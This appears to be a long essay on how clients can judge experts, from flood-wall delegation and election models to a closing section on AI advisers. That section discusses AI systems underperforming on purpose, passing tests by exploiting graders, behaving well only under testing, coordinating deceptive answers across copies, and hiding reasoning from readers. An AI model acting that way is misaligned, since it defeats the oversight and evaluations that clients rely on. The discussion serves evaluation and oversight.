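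Forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and receive scores, come closer to what Foster and Hart recommend. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite a 2020 study of geopolitical tournaments by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues. Participants who revised their forecasts more often also looked at more information and became more accurate over time. The accuracy of their first forecasts was unrelated to how often they revised, so a council that compared only first forecasts would have missed this difference. The result fits the idea that expertise is partly knowing where to look, although the frequent revisers may just have been keener people who do more of everything.

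AI systems can enter such tournaments too. A program can answer thousands of questions in the time a person needs for a few, so luck averages out of its score sooner. But a good score shows only memory or search if the answers were in the model's training text or the model could look them up, so the client has to rule out both. Calibration alone is even weaker evidence for a program than for a person, because a program can easily carry out the coin-tossing procedure.

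### Questions that nobody can score in time

None of this settles how high the wall should be. Suppose one engineer says that the river will rise above four metres in 1% of years, another says 2%, and the first is right. Her expected Brier score is better by 0.0001 a year, but luck typically moves the difference between their yearly scores by about 0.002, twenty times as much. It would take roughly 1,600 years for her expected total lead to reach twice the typical effect of luck over the same period.

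The council could shorten the test by scoring both engineers' predictions for many rivers. If 160 rivers flooded independently, ten years would be enough. But neighbouring rivers flood in the same storms, and predicting floods on distant rivers may require different knowledge.

Like predictions about rare events, predictions about options not taken can't be scored. An engineer may say that widening the channel upstream would lower the worst floods by half a metre, but if the town decides against widening it, nobody will find out whether the engineer was right. Other forecasts can't be checked until long after the decision that depends on them, such as forecasts of how the climate will affect the river by the end of the century.

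An adviser's record on predictions that can be scored is a guide to her other predictions only to the extent that both need the same skill. Two formulas may agree to within five centimetres on every flood below two metres, yet one gives four metres for the hundred-year flood and the other gives five. Both would have the same excellent record after ten years of weekly forecasts. Quick feedback also helps an engineer improve at weekly forecasts, but she gets almost none on floods that come once in a century.

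The council can choose test questions that are closer to the real one. It could give each engineer a short sample of the records from thirty other rivers, hold back the rest, and ask her to estimate the level that each river passed once in ten years. She has to work from a short sample in much the same way for the wall. An engineer who does badly at this probably shouldn't design a flood wall, but doing well doesn't show that she can extrapolate from the ten-year level to the hundred-year level.

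She may be honest about every figure that somebody will check and still exaggerate the height of the wall, as with the depth of the piles.

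## Deciding whether to let the expert rule

So far the council has kept the decision about its flood wall and tried to learn from what the engineer says. It could instead let her choose the height, which economists call delegation. She would build higher than the town needs, but she would use everything she knows about the river, including what she could not credibly tell the council.

### What the council gains by letting go

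In the earlier example, the engineer wanted every wall 1.2 metres too high, a bias of 0.12 on the model's scale. As an adviser she could credibly say only "low" or "high", and the council's average squared error was about 0.035. If she decides alone, every wall is 1.2 metres too high, so the squared error falls to 0.12², or 0.0144, and the typical miss falls from 1.9 metres to 1.2.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a client should prefer delegation to advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with his own uncertainty. For the wall, this takes one line of algebra. When the engineer's advice divides the possible heights into *N* intervals, the average squared error is

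1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

If *N* is at least 2, the second term alone is at least *b*², which is the entire loss from delegation. The council would therefore do better to let her decide whenever her advice would be informative. When her bias is between 2.5 and 2.9 metres, her advice would be worthless, but delegation still beats a blind guess. The result also doesn't depend on squaring the errors. With a bias of 1.2 metres, the average absolute error is about 1.5 metres with advice and 1.2 with delegation.

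The council can do better still by limiting the engineer's choice. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes the standard model, which Bengt Holmström published in 1984. The client cannot pay for good decisions, but he can say which decisions the expert may take, and his best rule is a ceiling. For a bias of 1.2 metres, the ceiling is 8.8 metres. Whenever the right height is above 7.6 metres, the engineer would like to build higher than the ceiling, so she builds to 8.8. A council that knew only that the right height was between 7.6 and 10 metres would also build to 8.8. The ceiling cuts the average squared error to *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or about 0.012.

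| Bias (metres) | Typical miss if she advises | If she decides | If she decides under the best ceiling | Best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

With a bias of five metres, the engineer always builds up to the ceiling, and the council might as well choose the height itself.

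Banning some middling heights too, so that the engineer can't add just a little, makes the council worse off, as Tanner (2018) explains in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*. If the council bans everything between four and six metres, an engineer who wants 4.5 builds four and one who wants 5.5 builds six. The average height stays the same but the walls vary more, and with squared losses, more variation means a larger expected loss. *Optimal Delegation* (2008) finds that an unbroken range is also best in a wider class of models, provided the two sides' preferences are close enough.

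All this requires the council to keep its word. If it could lower the wall afterwards, the engineer would ask for a higher one to allow for that, and her choice would again be only advice.

#### Keeping a veto

A council could let the engineer propose a height and keep the right to refuse it. Dessein found that keeping such a veto usually leaves the client worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

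Suppose the town has an old five-metre wall, which it will keep if it rejects the engineer's proposal. If the right height is 4.5 metres, the engineer wants 5.7. A council that understood this would keep the old wall, which is only half a metre too high. To get her proposal accepted, she therefore has to make the river look more dangerous than it is, and the council can no longer infer the right height from what she proposes. In *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016) show that a veto combines the faults of the other two arrangements, since the expert's choices are too high and her information is vague. They apply this to patients, who can refuse a treatment but can't prescribe themselves another. The doctor's bias then harms the patient through misdiagnosis as well as overtreatment, and the misdiagnosis can do more harm.

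*Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007), however, presents a model in which the veto does better. Lubensky and Schmidbauer attribute the disagreement to the models' different assumptions about how likely each answer is. The result also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the fallback were a wall of 8.8 metres, the council would accept every lower proposal and refuse every higher one, so the veto would have exactly the same effect as the ceiling. But if refusing meant having no wall, the council would refuse only when the town needed less than 1.2 metres, so the veto would hardly restrain the engineer.

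#### Managers in the laboratory

In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) tested these choices with 466 people in Amsterdam. A manager and a worker had three possible projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite earned the manager 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's favourite earned the manager 10 and the worker 120, and a compromise earned each of them 80. Managers who had to delegate could first rule out projects.

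| Chance that interests conflict | Best rule for the manager | Managers who allowed all three projects | Average number allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Allow everything | 66% | 2.6 |
| 40% | Ban the worker's favourite | 14% | 1.9 |
| 60% | Allow only the manager's favourite | 13% | 1.7 |

Managers tightened the limits roughly as theory recommends, although most still left the worker some choice when they should have left none. When managers could choose between delegating and asking for advice, their choice did not depend significantly on how far interests agreed, and many kept the decision. Keeping it was less of a mistake than Dessein's result suggests, because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and lied mainly when interests conflicted, so their advice was more useful than the simpler predictions implied.

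### When she may not know the answer

The case for delegation depends on the engineer knowing the right height. If she is an impostor who picks a height at random between zero and ten metres, her average squared error is 1/6, or 0.167, twice what the council would get by building five metres without asking anyone. If the chance that she is an impostor is *p*, the average squared error under full delegation is 0.0144(1 − *p*) + 0.167*p*, which is worse than building five metres once *p* passes about 45%.

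Advice becomes the better choice well before that, because a council that only takes advice can discount it. If the council asks only for "low" or "high", and an impostor gives each answer as often as a real expert would, advice becomes better than full delegation at about 26%.

A ceiling alone doesn't help much here, since an impostor is as likely to build too low as too high. The council also needs a floor, which it would never impose on a competent engineer who always errs upwards. The table shows the average squared error for several rules, assuming that an impostor picks at random among the heights each rule allows.

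| Chance of an impostor | Any height | Up to 8.8 metres | Between 3 and 8 metres | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| 30% | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.057 |
| 60% | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.072 | 0.074 |

The narrow range leaves the council slightly worse off if the engineer is competent and much better off if she isn't. Under that rule, delegation is better than a blind guess as long as the chance that she is an impostor is below about 73%.

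Anesi and Seidmann prove that when the bias is neither very small nor very large, some less expert agent serves the client better than a full expert. Suppose an engineer can tell only which quarter of the range the right height is in, and the council lets her build 1.25, 3.75, 6.25 or 8.75 metres. These options are far enough apart that, even with a bias of 1.2 metres, she builds the one in the right quarter. Her average squared error is 0.005, less than half the full expert's under the best ceiling. A full expert with the same four options would do worse, because if she knew that the right height was two metres, she would want 3.2 and so build 3.75 rather than 1.25. The council wouldn't even have to delegate to the less expert engineer, who would also name the right quarter if it only asked for her advice.

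### When nobody knows her bias

Delegating is worse for a council that doesn't know the engineer's bias. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.4 or 2 metres. The average is still 1.2 metres, but the expected loss from full delegation rises from 0.014 to 0.021 because large errors count for more. The best ceiling drops to about 8.6 metres and reduces the expected loss to 0.016.

The council could also let the engineer choose between rules. Tanner proves that this doesn't help when losses are squared, because a single ceiling is then best whatever the possible biases are. It can help a client who minds large errors less. In his example, rescaled to the wall, the engineer's bias is either one metre or four, and the loss is the size of the error. The council offers two permits, one for walls of 1–4 or 6–7 metres and the other for walls of 4–6.9 metres. The more biased engineer takes the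 second, because she would rarely build a low wall anyway. The less biased engineer takes the first, giving up heights between 4 and 6 metres to keep the low ones.

A client who doesn't know what the expert wants can't predict which option she will choose from those a rule allows. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2025) therefore judges each rule by the worst choice the expert might make.

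If the expert has many similar decisions to make, a budget can make her bias almost irrelevant. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) studies rules, including budgets, under which experts with different preferences all act as if they shared the client's. For example, a regional authority might give the engineer 50 metres of wall to divide among ten towns with unrelated rivers. She would like an extra 1.2 metres everywhere, but whatever she adds in one town she has to take from another, so she divides the height as the rivers require. The only remaining error arises because the total may be too large or too small for these ten rivers. This error averages about 0.008 per wall, and would be the same if her bias were three metres. The budget fails if she favours one town over the others, for instance because her cousin is building there.

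### When the council cannot take the decision back

Suppose the town will face ten such decisions, and the engineer is either the expert with a bias of 1.2 metres or an impostor who picks at random. If the council can dismiss an impostor, it goes back to deciding without expert information.

| Can the council end the arrangement? | Highest chance of an impostor at which it should still delegate |
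|---|---|
| No | 45% |
| Yes, and it recognises an impostor after one decision | 89% |
| Yes, but each bad decision has only a 5% chance of exposing her | 51% |

The right to dismiss the expert is very valuable, but only if her mistakes come to light. A town that never learns how high its walls should be is not much safer with a contract it can end than with one it can't.

A permanent handover has another drawback. These figures are based on a constant bias, but an engineer who no longer has to please the council may let her bias grow. If it grew by 30 centimetres with every wall, her decisions would be worse than a blind guess by the seventh. Before the council gives up the right to dismiss her, it has to judge both her current bias and how it might change.

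### Rulers who want to look competent

Voters also delegate decisions to politicians and can take that power back at the next election. But if voters can't tell whether a decision was good, they have to judge the politician by the decision itself. Hans Gersbach studied how this affects politicians in *The Paradox of Competence* (2004), and later renamed the problem the "curse of competence".

He divides politicians into statesmen, who care about long-term results, and office seekers (populists, in the earlier version), who care about what voters think of them. Either kind may be competent or incompetent. Suppose a minister has to decide whether to start a flood wall now or wait for better data. The chances that she is a statesman, that she is competent and that the wall is urgent are each one half. Only a competent minister can tell whether the wall is urgent. A competent statesman starts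 at once if it is, and an incompetent statesman waits. Starting at once therefore looks like a sign of competence, so office seekers copy it.

Suppose the country gains 2 from starting now if the wall is urgent and loses 8 or 5 if it isn't. The last two columns show the average result of an office seeker's decision.

| What voters judge | Office seekers who start at once | Average result if haste costs 8 | Average result if haste costs 5 |
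|---|---|---|---|
| Motive only | 25% | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| Motive and competence equally | 50% | −0.25 | 0.13 |
| Competence only | 100% | −3.00 | −1.50 |

If voters care only about competence, every office seeker starts building. Voters then think a minister who starts is 60% likely to be competent and one who waits is 33% likely, so no office seeker wants to wait. If voters judge only motive, office seekers start a quarter of the time, as often as statesmen do.

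Voters learn nothing about the minister's motive in that case, because both kinds of minister now behave alike. Voters gain only because office seekers have stopped showing off. But a competent office seeker now puts off half of the urgent walls for fear of seeming too eager. In the example, ignoring competence is therefore best only if a hasty wall does more than three times as much harm as an urgent one does good. Judging competence alone is the worst rule in both columns.

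Gersbach expects the largest distortions for credence policies, whose effects voters can't trace back to the decision even later. With flood walls, the river's real condition doesn't become public before the election, so voters can't recognize a minister who built needlessly as incompetent, and office seekers have more reason to bluff. Bank regulation has the same problem, because voters in a country that avoids a crisis can't tell whether its rules prevented one.

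Voters may have another reason to be wary of competent politicians. Mizuno and Okazawa (2019), in *Why do voters elect less qualified candidates?*, assume that voters can see how competent a politician is but not whether she shares their aims. A competent politician whose likely challenger is less able knows that voters will re-elect her even if she acts against their wishes. A less able politician has to earn re-election by doing what voters want. So voters who care more about policy than about skill may sensibly prefer the weaker candidate. If a capable challenger is likely to appear, the competent politician also has to do what voters want.

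### Pandering, and officials who never face voters

A politician can also win votes by doing what voters already believe is right. In *Leadership and Pandering*, Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001) model an elected leader who follows public opinion against her own information only if the race is close and voters are unlikely to learn before the election how the policy turned out.

Suppose voters think there is a 70% chance that a low wall is enough. Half of all ministers always know the right answer, while the others have information that is right 80% of the time. One of these others receives information that makes her 63% sure the town needs a high wall. If she recommends one, voters will lower their estimate of the chance that she is well informed from 50% to 44%, because well-informed ministers recommend high walls less often. If she recommends a low wall, they will raise it to 53%.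 In a close race that difference may decide whether she keeps her job, and a flood is unlikely to expose her before the election. Her situation is like that of the honest adviser who shades her advice to protect her reputation, except that the minister also carries out the bad advice. Canes-Wrone and colleagues also describe the opposite temptation, "fake leadership", in which a politician defies public opinion against her own information in order to look well informed.

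One remedy is to give the decision to somebody who doesn't need votes. Maskin and Tirole compare elected officials with officials whom voters can't remove in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004). Suppose 70% of officials want what the public wants, the public's first guess is right 60% of the time, and there is one decision in each of two terms. Officials know the right answer and badly want to stay in office.

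| Who decides | Expected right decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| The public itself | 1.2 |
| An elected official, when voters learn the result too late | 1.3 |
| An official whom voters cannot remove | 1.4 |
| An elected official, when voters learn the result in time | 1.7 |

Fear of removal makes even a badly motivated official choose correctly in her first term if results come quickly, but it makes a well-motivated one follow public opinion if results come late. Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials should not have to seek re-election when the public knows little about the right choice, finding out is expensive, and feedback is slow, all of which are true of a flood wall.

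But the official in the third row is right only when she shares the public's aims. If 55% of officials shared them, instead of 70%, she would make 1.1 right decisions on average, and the public would do better to decide for itself. She also has to know the answer, so impostors are a problem here too. A flood authority that voters can't remove therefore needs the floor and the ceiling more than an elected one does, and somebody has to choose its members well.

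Elections may also do little to make politicians examine a policy before carrying it out. In *Do Elections Lead to Informed Public Decisions?*, Swank and Visser (2003) model a politician who can choose to do so, and conclude that examination happens "in spite of, rather than thanks to, elections".

### When citizens can trust a speaker

Citizens don't have to judge a policy themselves if they can rely on someone who understands it. Lupia and McCubbins (1998), in *The Democratic Dilemma*, set out when this works. A speaker can persuade a citizen if he believes that she knows more than he does and has a reason to tell him the truth. The reason may be that their interests agree. It may also come from outside, if she would be penalized for lying, if others might check what she says, or if she has to make a visible and substantial effort to say it.

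Whether a speaker persuades a citizen depends on whether he believes she is knowledgeable and has a reason to be truthful, but he learns something true only if he is right about both. In laboratory experiments, people guessed the results of coin tosses after hearing from a speaker who might have seen the coin. They tended to follow her when the rules gave her a reason to be truthful and to ignore her when they didn't. On this view, voters can make reasonable choices without knowing much about policy, as long as they know whom to listen to.

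Judging the speaker was easier in the coin-toss experiment than it is in politics, because the experimenters told people what the speaker stood to gain. An interest group doesn't announce that it will profit from taller walls. A voter who wrongly believes the group shares his interests will feel just as well informed as one who has chosen his adviser well, and he may never discover his mistake.

The outside safeguards also need somebody who can recognise a lie, so they fail for credence goods for the same reason that liability does.

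A defender of Lupia and McCubbins could reply that voters can compare speakers who have opposing interests, as the council can with its rival engineers. Such comparisons help less when every group that understands the question gains from the same answer.

### What term limits reveal

Elections can improve government by selecting able people or by making officials afraid of losing office. Term limits help researchers separate these two effects, because an official in her last permitted term no longer faces re-election.

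In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Besley and Case studied US governors from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor could not run again, and state income fell while term limits applied. But a governor in her second and final term has already won re-election, so she may be more capable than a newcomer. Comparing the two therefore mixes any difference in ability with the effect of no longer facing re-election.

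Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) avoided the problem in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* by using differences in term limits between states and over time.

| Governor | Can run again | Has already won re-election |
|---|---|---|
| First term, in a state with a one-term limit | No | No |
| First term, in any other state | Yes | No |
| Second term, in a state with a two-term limit | No | Yes |
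| Second term, in a state without a limit | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the governor can run again, so comparing them shows the effect of fear. Comparing the second row with the fourth shows the effect of ability, which here includes experience in the job. Alt and colleagues found both effects. Growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again than under those who couldn't. The same was true of re-elected governors compared with first-term ones. Together, the two effects also explain why the effect of term limits seemed to disappear in later data. As states moved from one-term to two-term limits, more of the governors in their last term were people voters had already re-elected, and their greater ability hid the effect of losing that fear.

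The clearest estimate comes from Brazil, where the national government chose municipalities for audit by lottery. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that mayors who could run again misused 27% less money than mayors in their final term. The difference remained when they compared final-term mayors only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, so ability is a less likely explanation. The difference was larger where people had less access to information and courts were less likely to punish corruption.

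When fear of removal makes every politician behave well, though, voters can't tell the good ones from the rest, as Dal Bó and Finan (2018) note in *Progress and Perspectives in the Study of Political Selection*. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that a two-term limit can therefore help voters. It makes office less valuable, so a first-term politician with bad aims has less reason to hide them, and voters can deny her a second term. But a review for the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government points out that a limit also removes good officials whom voters would have kept.

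This evidence is limited because researchers can't assign people to office at random and, according to Dal Bó and Finan, often know little more than the losing candidates' names. The studies also cover only outcomes that somebody could measure, such as growth, taxes and missing money, so they don't show how elections affect credence policies.

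## Which signals an advanced AI cannot fake cheaply

Suppose the council puts its question about the flood wall to an advanced AI system instead of an engineer. The system can write the sixty-page proposal in a minute, just as language models now write job applications, and it can keep answering questions indefinitely. It can produce some evidence with almost no effort that a dishonest engineer would need great effort to produce, while other evidence is hard for anyone to fake. The council therefore has to reassess each signal, starting with those of competence.

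### Eloquence

An AI that argues well may still be wrong, and listeners are poor at noticing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants by text. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

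| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14, depending on the study |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

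The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Across the groups, the number of checkable claims a persuader made, true or false, predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones.

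A council member who feels well informed after talking with an AI should give that feeling very little weight. The council can ask for one claim at a time and have someone check it before asking for the next. The AI would then lose the advantage of making many claims at once, though its claims wouldn't be any truer.

The participants were survey volunteers discussing political opinions with strangers, and a council spending its own money may be more careful. The AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. That fading would do little to protect a council that signs the contract the same week.

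### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is much better evidence of competence than a speech, if somebody checks it. A computer can check proofs written in the programming language Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so eloquence doesn't help.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The rest were written only in ordinary mathematical prose.

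For a non-mathematician, a result without a Lean proof is close to a credence good until experts have read it. OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 results that needed repairs, and they consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

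The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts to turn out right or repairable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But he expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the proofs that the proof assistant Lean has not checked. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, found some of the texts so badly written that he would probably have deleted them had a stranger emailed them. Because Lean checks only the formal proof, it can confirm a badly written result that a busy expert would have thrown away.

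OpenAI had set a higher standard two months earlier, when it published ten selected results. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. In Lean, the word "sorry" marks a skipped step, and it did not appear in OpenAI's files. An impostor could fake such a proof only by finding a flaw in Lean or by proving something other than what he claimed.

#### Proving the wrong thing

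It is easy to prove something slightly different by accident. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The statement is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The false proof used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the right answer is 1. When they asked the chatbot to put this argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, so Lean accepted a valid proof even though the written one was still wrong.

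Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For example, one estimate in the paper is stronger than the one established in Lean. They say the Lean code cannot show that the written proof is right, but they do not say the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

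A client who only needs the theorem can accept that. A mistranslation of the theorem into Lean would be a bigger problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the October release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is much quicker than reading a whole proof, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

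#### What a proof leaves open

A firm can also claim a proof without showing it. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Everybody else still had only the firm's statement.

A proof also does not show how much help its author had. OpenAI said nearly every paper in the October release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results. If ten thousand agents had worked on a theorem, it would still be true, but a client who hired one agent would get less than he expected.

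A mathematical proof can't settle how high the council should build its wall. A program might prove that a four-metre design can bear a given weight of water, and Lean could check the calculation. But the proof would assume the size of the hundred-year flood, which is what the council needs help estimating.

### Why success proves more than failure

If a system solves a hard problem whose answer nobody knew, it had the ability to solve it, at least with whatever help it received. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may instead have needed more time, a better prompt or another tool. It may also have failed on purpose, if it stood to gain from seeming weak.

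Failures are weak evidence of inability even without any of these complications. A system that solves 9% of problems of a certain kind has a 39% chance of failing ten in a row, so a council that gave up after ten failures would often reject a system that can solve some of them.

A few convincing successes are enough to show a client that an adviser is able. Scored forecasts can be one source of these, once the client has made sure that the system did not remember or look up the answers. It is harder to be sure that a system is *unable* to do something, such as deceive its inspectors, because the client would have to show that it fails for lack of ability, however hard it tries and whatever help it has.

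#### The same results under different rules

A success rate also depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI's October release supports at least three different rates, all approximate because the number of problems is a round figure.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any claimed progress | 372 | 9% |
| A claimed full solution | 234 | 6% |
| A main result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 4% |

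Even the highest of these is far below the 45% that Leech and colleagues cite from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The later problems may have been harder, but outsiders can't judge that without the full list. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Cheating makes scoring harder still. Suppose a system attempts 100 programming tasks, solves 60 properly, and passes another 20 by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks the answers. Its score is 80% if the evaluator counts those 20 as successes, 60% if he counts them as failures, and 75% if he excludes them. Each figure is defensible. The 60% is the best guide to the work a client would receive, while the 80% is a better measure of what the system can achieve by any means available. A client should ask how many tasks the system passed by cheating as well as its score, because those cases are a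 warning about how it behaves when it can get credit without doing the work.

### Research that only experts can judge

Most expert work produces neither a proof nor a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on such work using the research questions from two papers about AI, which were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

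The agents did all the programming without help, but both papers failed. The graders gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, tested others on tiny or artificial datasets, and presented the weak results as findings. They also spent less than half their budget. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions.

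The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In this case the AI systems were better at finding faults than at fixing them, so a client might have learned more from their reviews than from their papers.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models may also do better than the agents that failed. But the method is hard to cheat, because an agent would have to satisfy graders who know the question thoroughly, and it wouldn't have seen their answer.

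Acceptance by an ordinary scientific conference is easier to get by luck. Kirgis and colleagues describe two trials at a leading AI conference in which separate committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones accepted. If each bad paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

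The council could use the same idea. If engineers in another valley had just finished an unpublished flood study, the council could give the AI system their records and ask those engineers to grade its report. A good grade would show that the system meets the profession's standard, but not that the profession is right about hundred-year floods.

### What good conduct costs a bad system

A theorem is no evidence of how a system would treat a client who cannot check its advice. Here, a badly motivated system is one that would serve something other than the client's interests whenever it could get away with it. Its developer may have trained it to sell something, or training may have had an unintended effect. As in Spence's model, a signal of good motives is useful only if it is harder for a badly motivated system to send than for a well-motivated one.

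#### Statements and instructions

An AI system gives up nothing by saying that it puts the client first, whatever its motives. It was trained on many descriptions of honest advisers and can imitate any of them.

A published objective is a somewhat better signal if an inspector has compared it with the developer's real instructions. But this comparison won't reveal a tendency that the system picked up in training and nobody wrote down.

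#### Behaviour in tests

A bad system that behaves well in a test gives up only what it could have gained by misbehaving there, which is usually nothing. The signal requires a greater sacrifice when the system cannot tell tests from real opportunities, because it must then give up real gains as well.

Suppose a bad system gains 100 by cheating a real client and loses 20 by cheating in a test, because its developer then retrains it. If it can't tell tests from real cases, it gains from cheating on average only when there are fewer than five tests for every real case. If the gain were 1,000, the threshold would be 50. Enough tests would secure good behaviour in either case, but they wouldn't show whether the system was well motivated or merely deterred.

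Some opportunities are also hard to imitate. A tester can invent a convincing request for tax advice, but it would be very difficult to stage a situation in which a system appears to gain control of a country's flood defences.

#### Giving up a gain

An engineer who tells a council that it needs less concrete gives up part of her fee, but an AI system usually has no fee to lose. If it advises a customer against buying its developer's product, the developer loses the sale, so the advice is mainly evidence of how the developer trained it.

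A system with aims of its own could give up small gains to win trust, like the enemy in Sobel's model who tells the truth until the stakes are high. Passing up a gain would be strong evidence of trustworthiness only if that gain were comparable with anything the system could expect later. A client can't safely arrange such a test, because he would have to offer the system something whose loss would do him serious harm.

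#### Agreement among copies

With some computing time, copies of one model can give the council a thousand matching opinions, but these count as only one. If the model has a motive to mislead, every copy shares it, and the copies can coordinate their answers without communicating because each can work out what the others will say.

Checking an AI's answers with another developer's model provides some evidence that they are right, but often less than it seems. If both models learned from much of the same text, the second will probably accept many of the first's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

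#### Looking inside

Inspecting how a system works could give a better signal, because a bad system would have to disguise its internal processes as well as its answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an inspector who reads it may find a plan to mislead the client, which would be strong evidence against the system.

A clean record of reasoning is much weaker evidence in a model's favour. The written steps may leave out what determined the answer, or justify an answer the model had already reached by other means. A model can also do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and if it has learned that people read its reasoning, it may adjust what it writes.

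Researchers can instead look for patterns in the model's internal activity that appear when it deceives. To find these patterns, they need cases in which they already know the model is deceiving. They can create such cases, much as Kerschbamer and colleagues planted faults in computers, but deception that arises on its own may look different. Faking these measurements is probably harder than faking a friendly answer, though nobody yet knows how much harder.

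### How training spoils a signal

Any of these signals can become easier to fake if a developer trains the system on it. Suppose 90% of well-motivated systems admit their mistakes without being asked, but only 20% of badly motivated ones do. A client who started with even odds and saw a system admit a mistake unprompted should be 82% confident that it was well motivated.

The developer now rewards the system whenever it admits a mistake. Training strengthens whatever produces the reward, which may be real candour or only a habit of making small confessions. If 99% of both kinds of system now admit mistakes, an admission doesn't help the client tell them apart, and his odds are even again.

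Training may have made some systems more honest, as developers usually intend. The client should then assign a higher initial probability to a system being honest, but he can't tell from the confessions whether the training had this effect. For that he needs a different kind of evidence that the developer didn't train on.

The same problem arises when a developer uses a test only to choose between versions. Suppose a badly motivated version has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer makes 20 such versions and the results are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one will pass, and the client will receive one that passed. An outside evaluator should therefore keep some tests secret and ask how many earlier versions failed.

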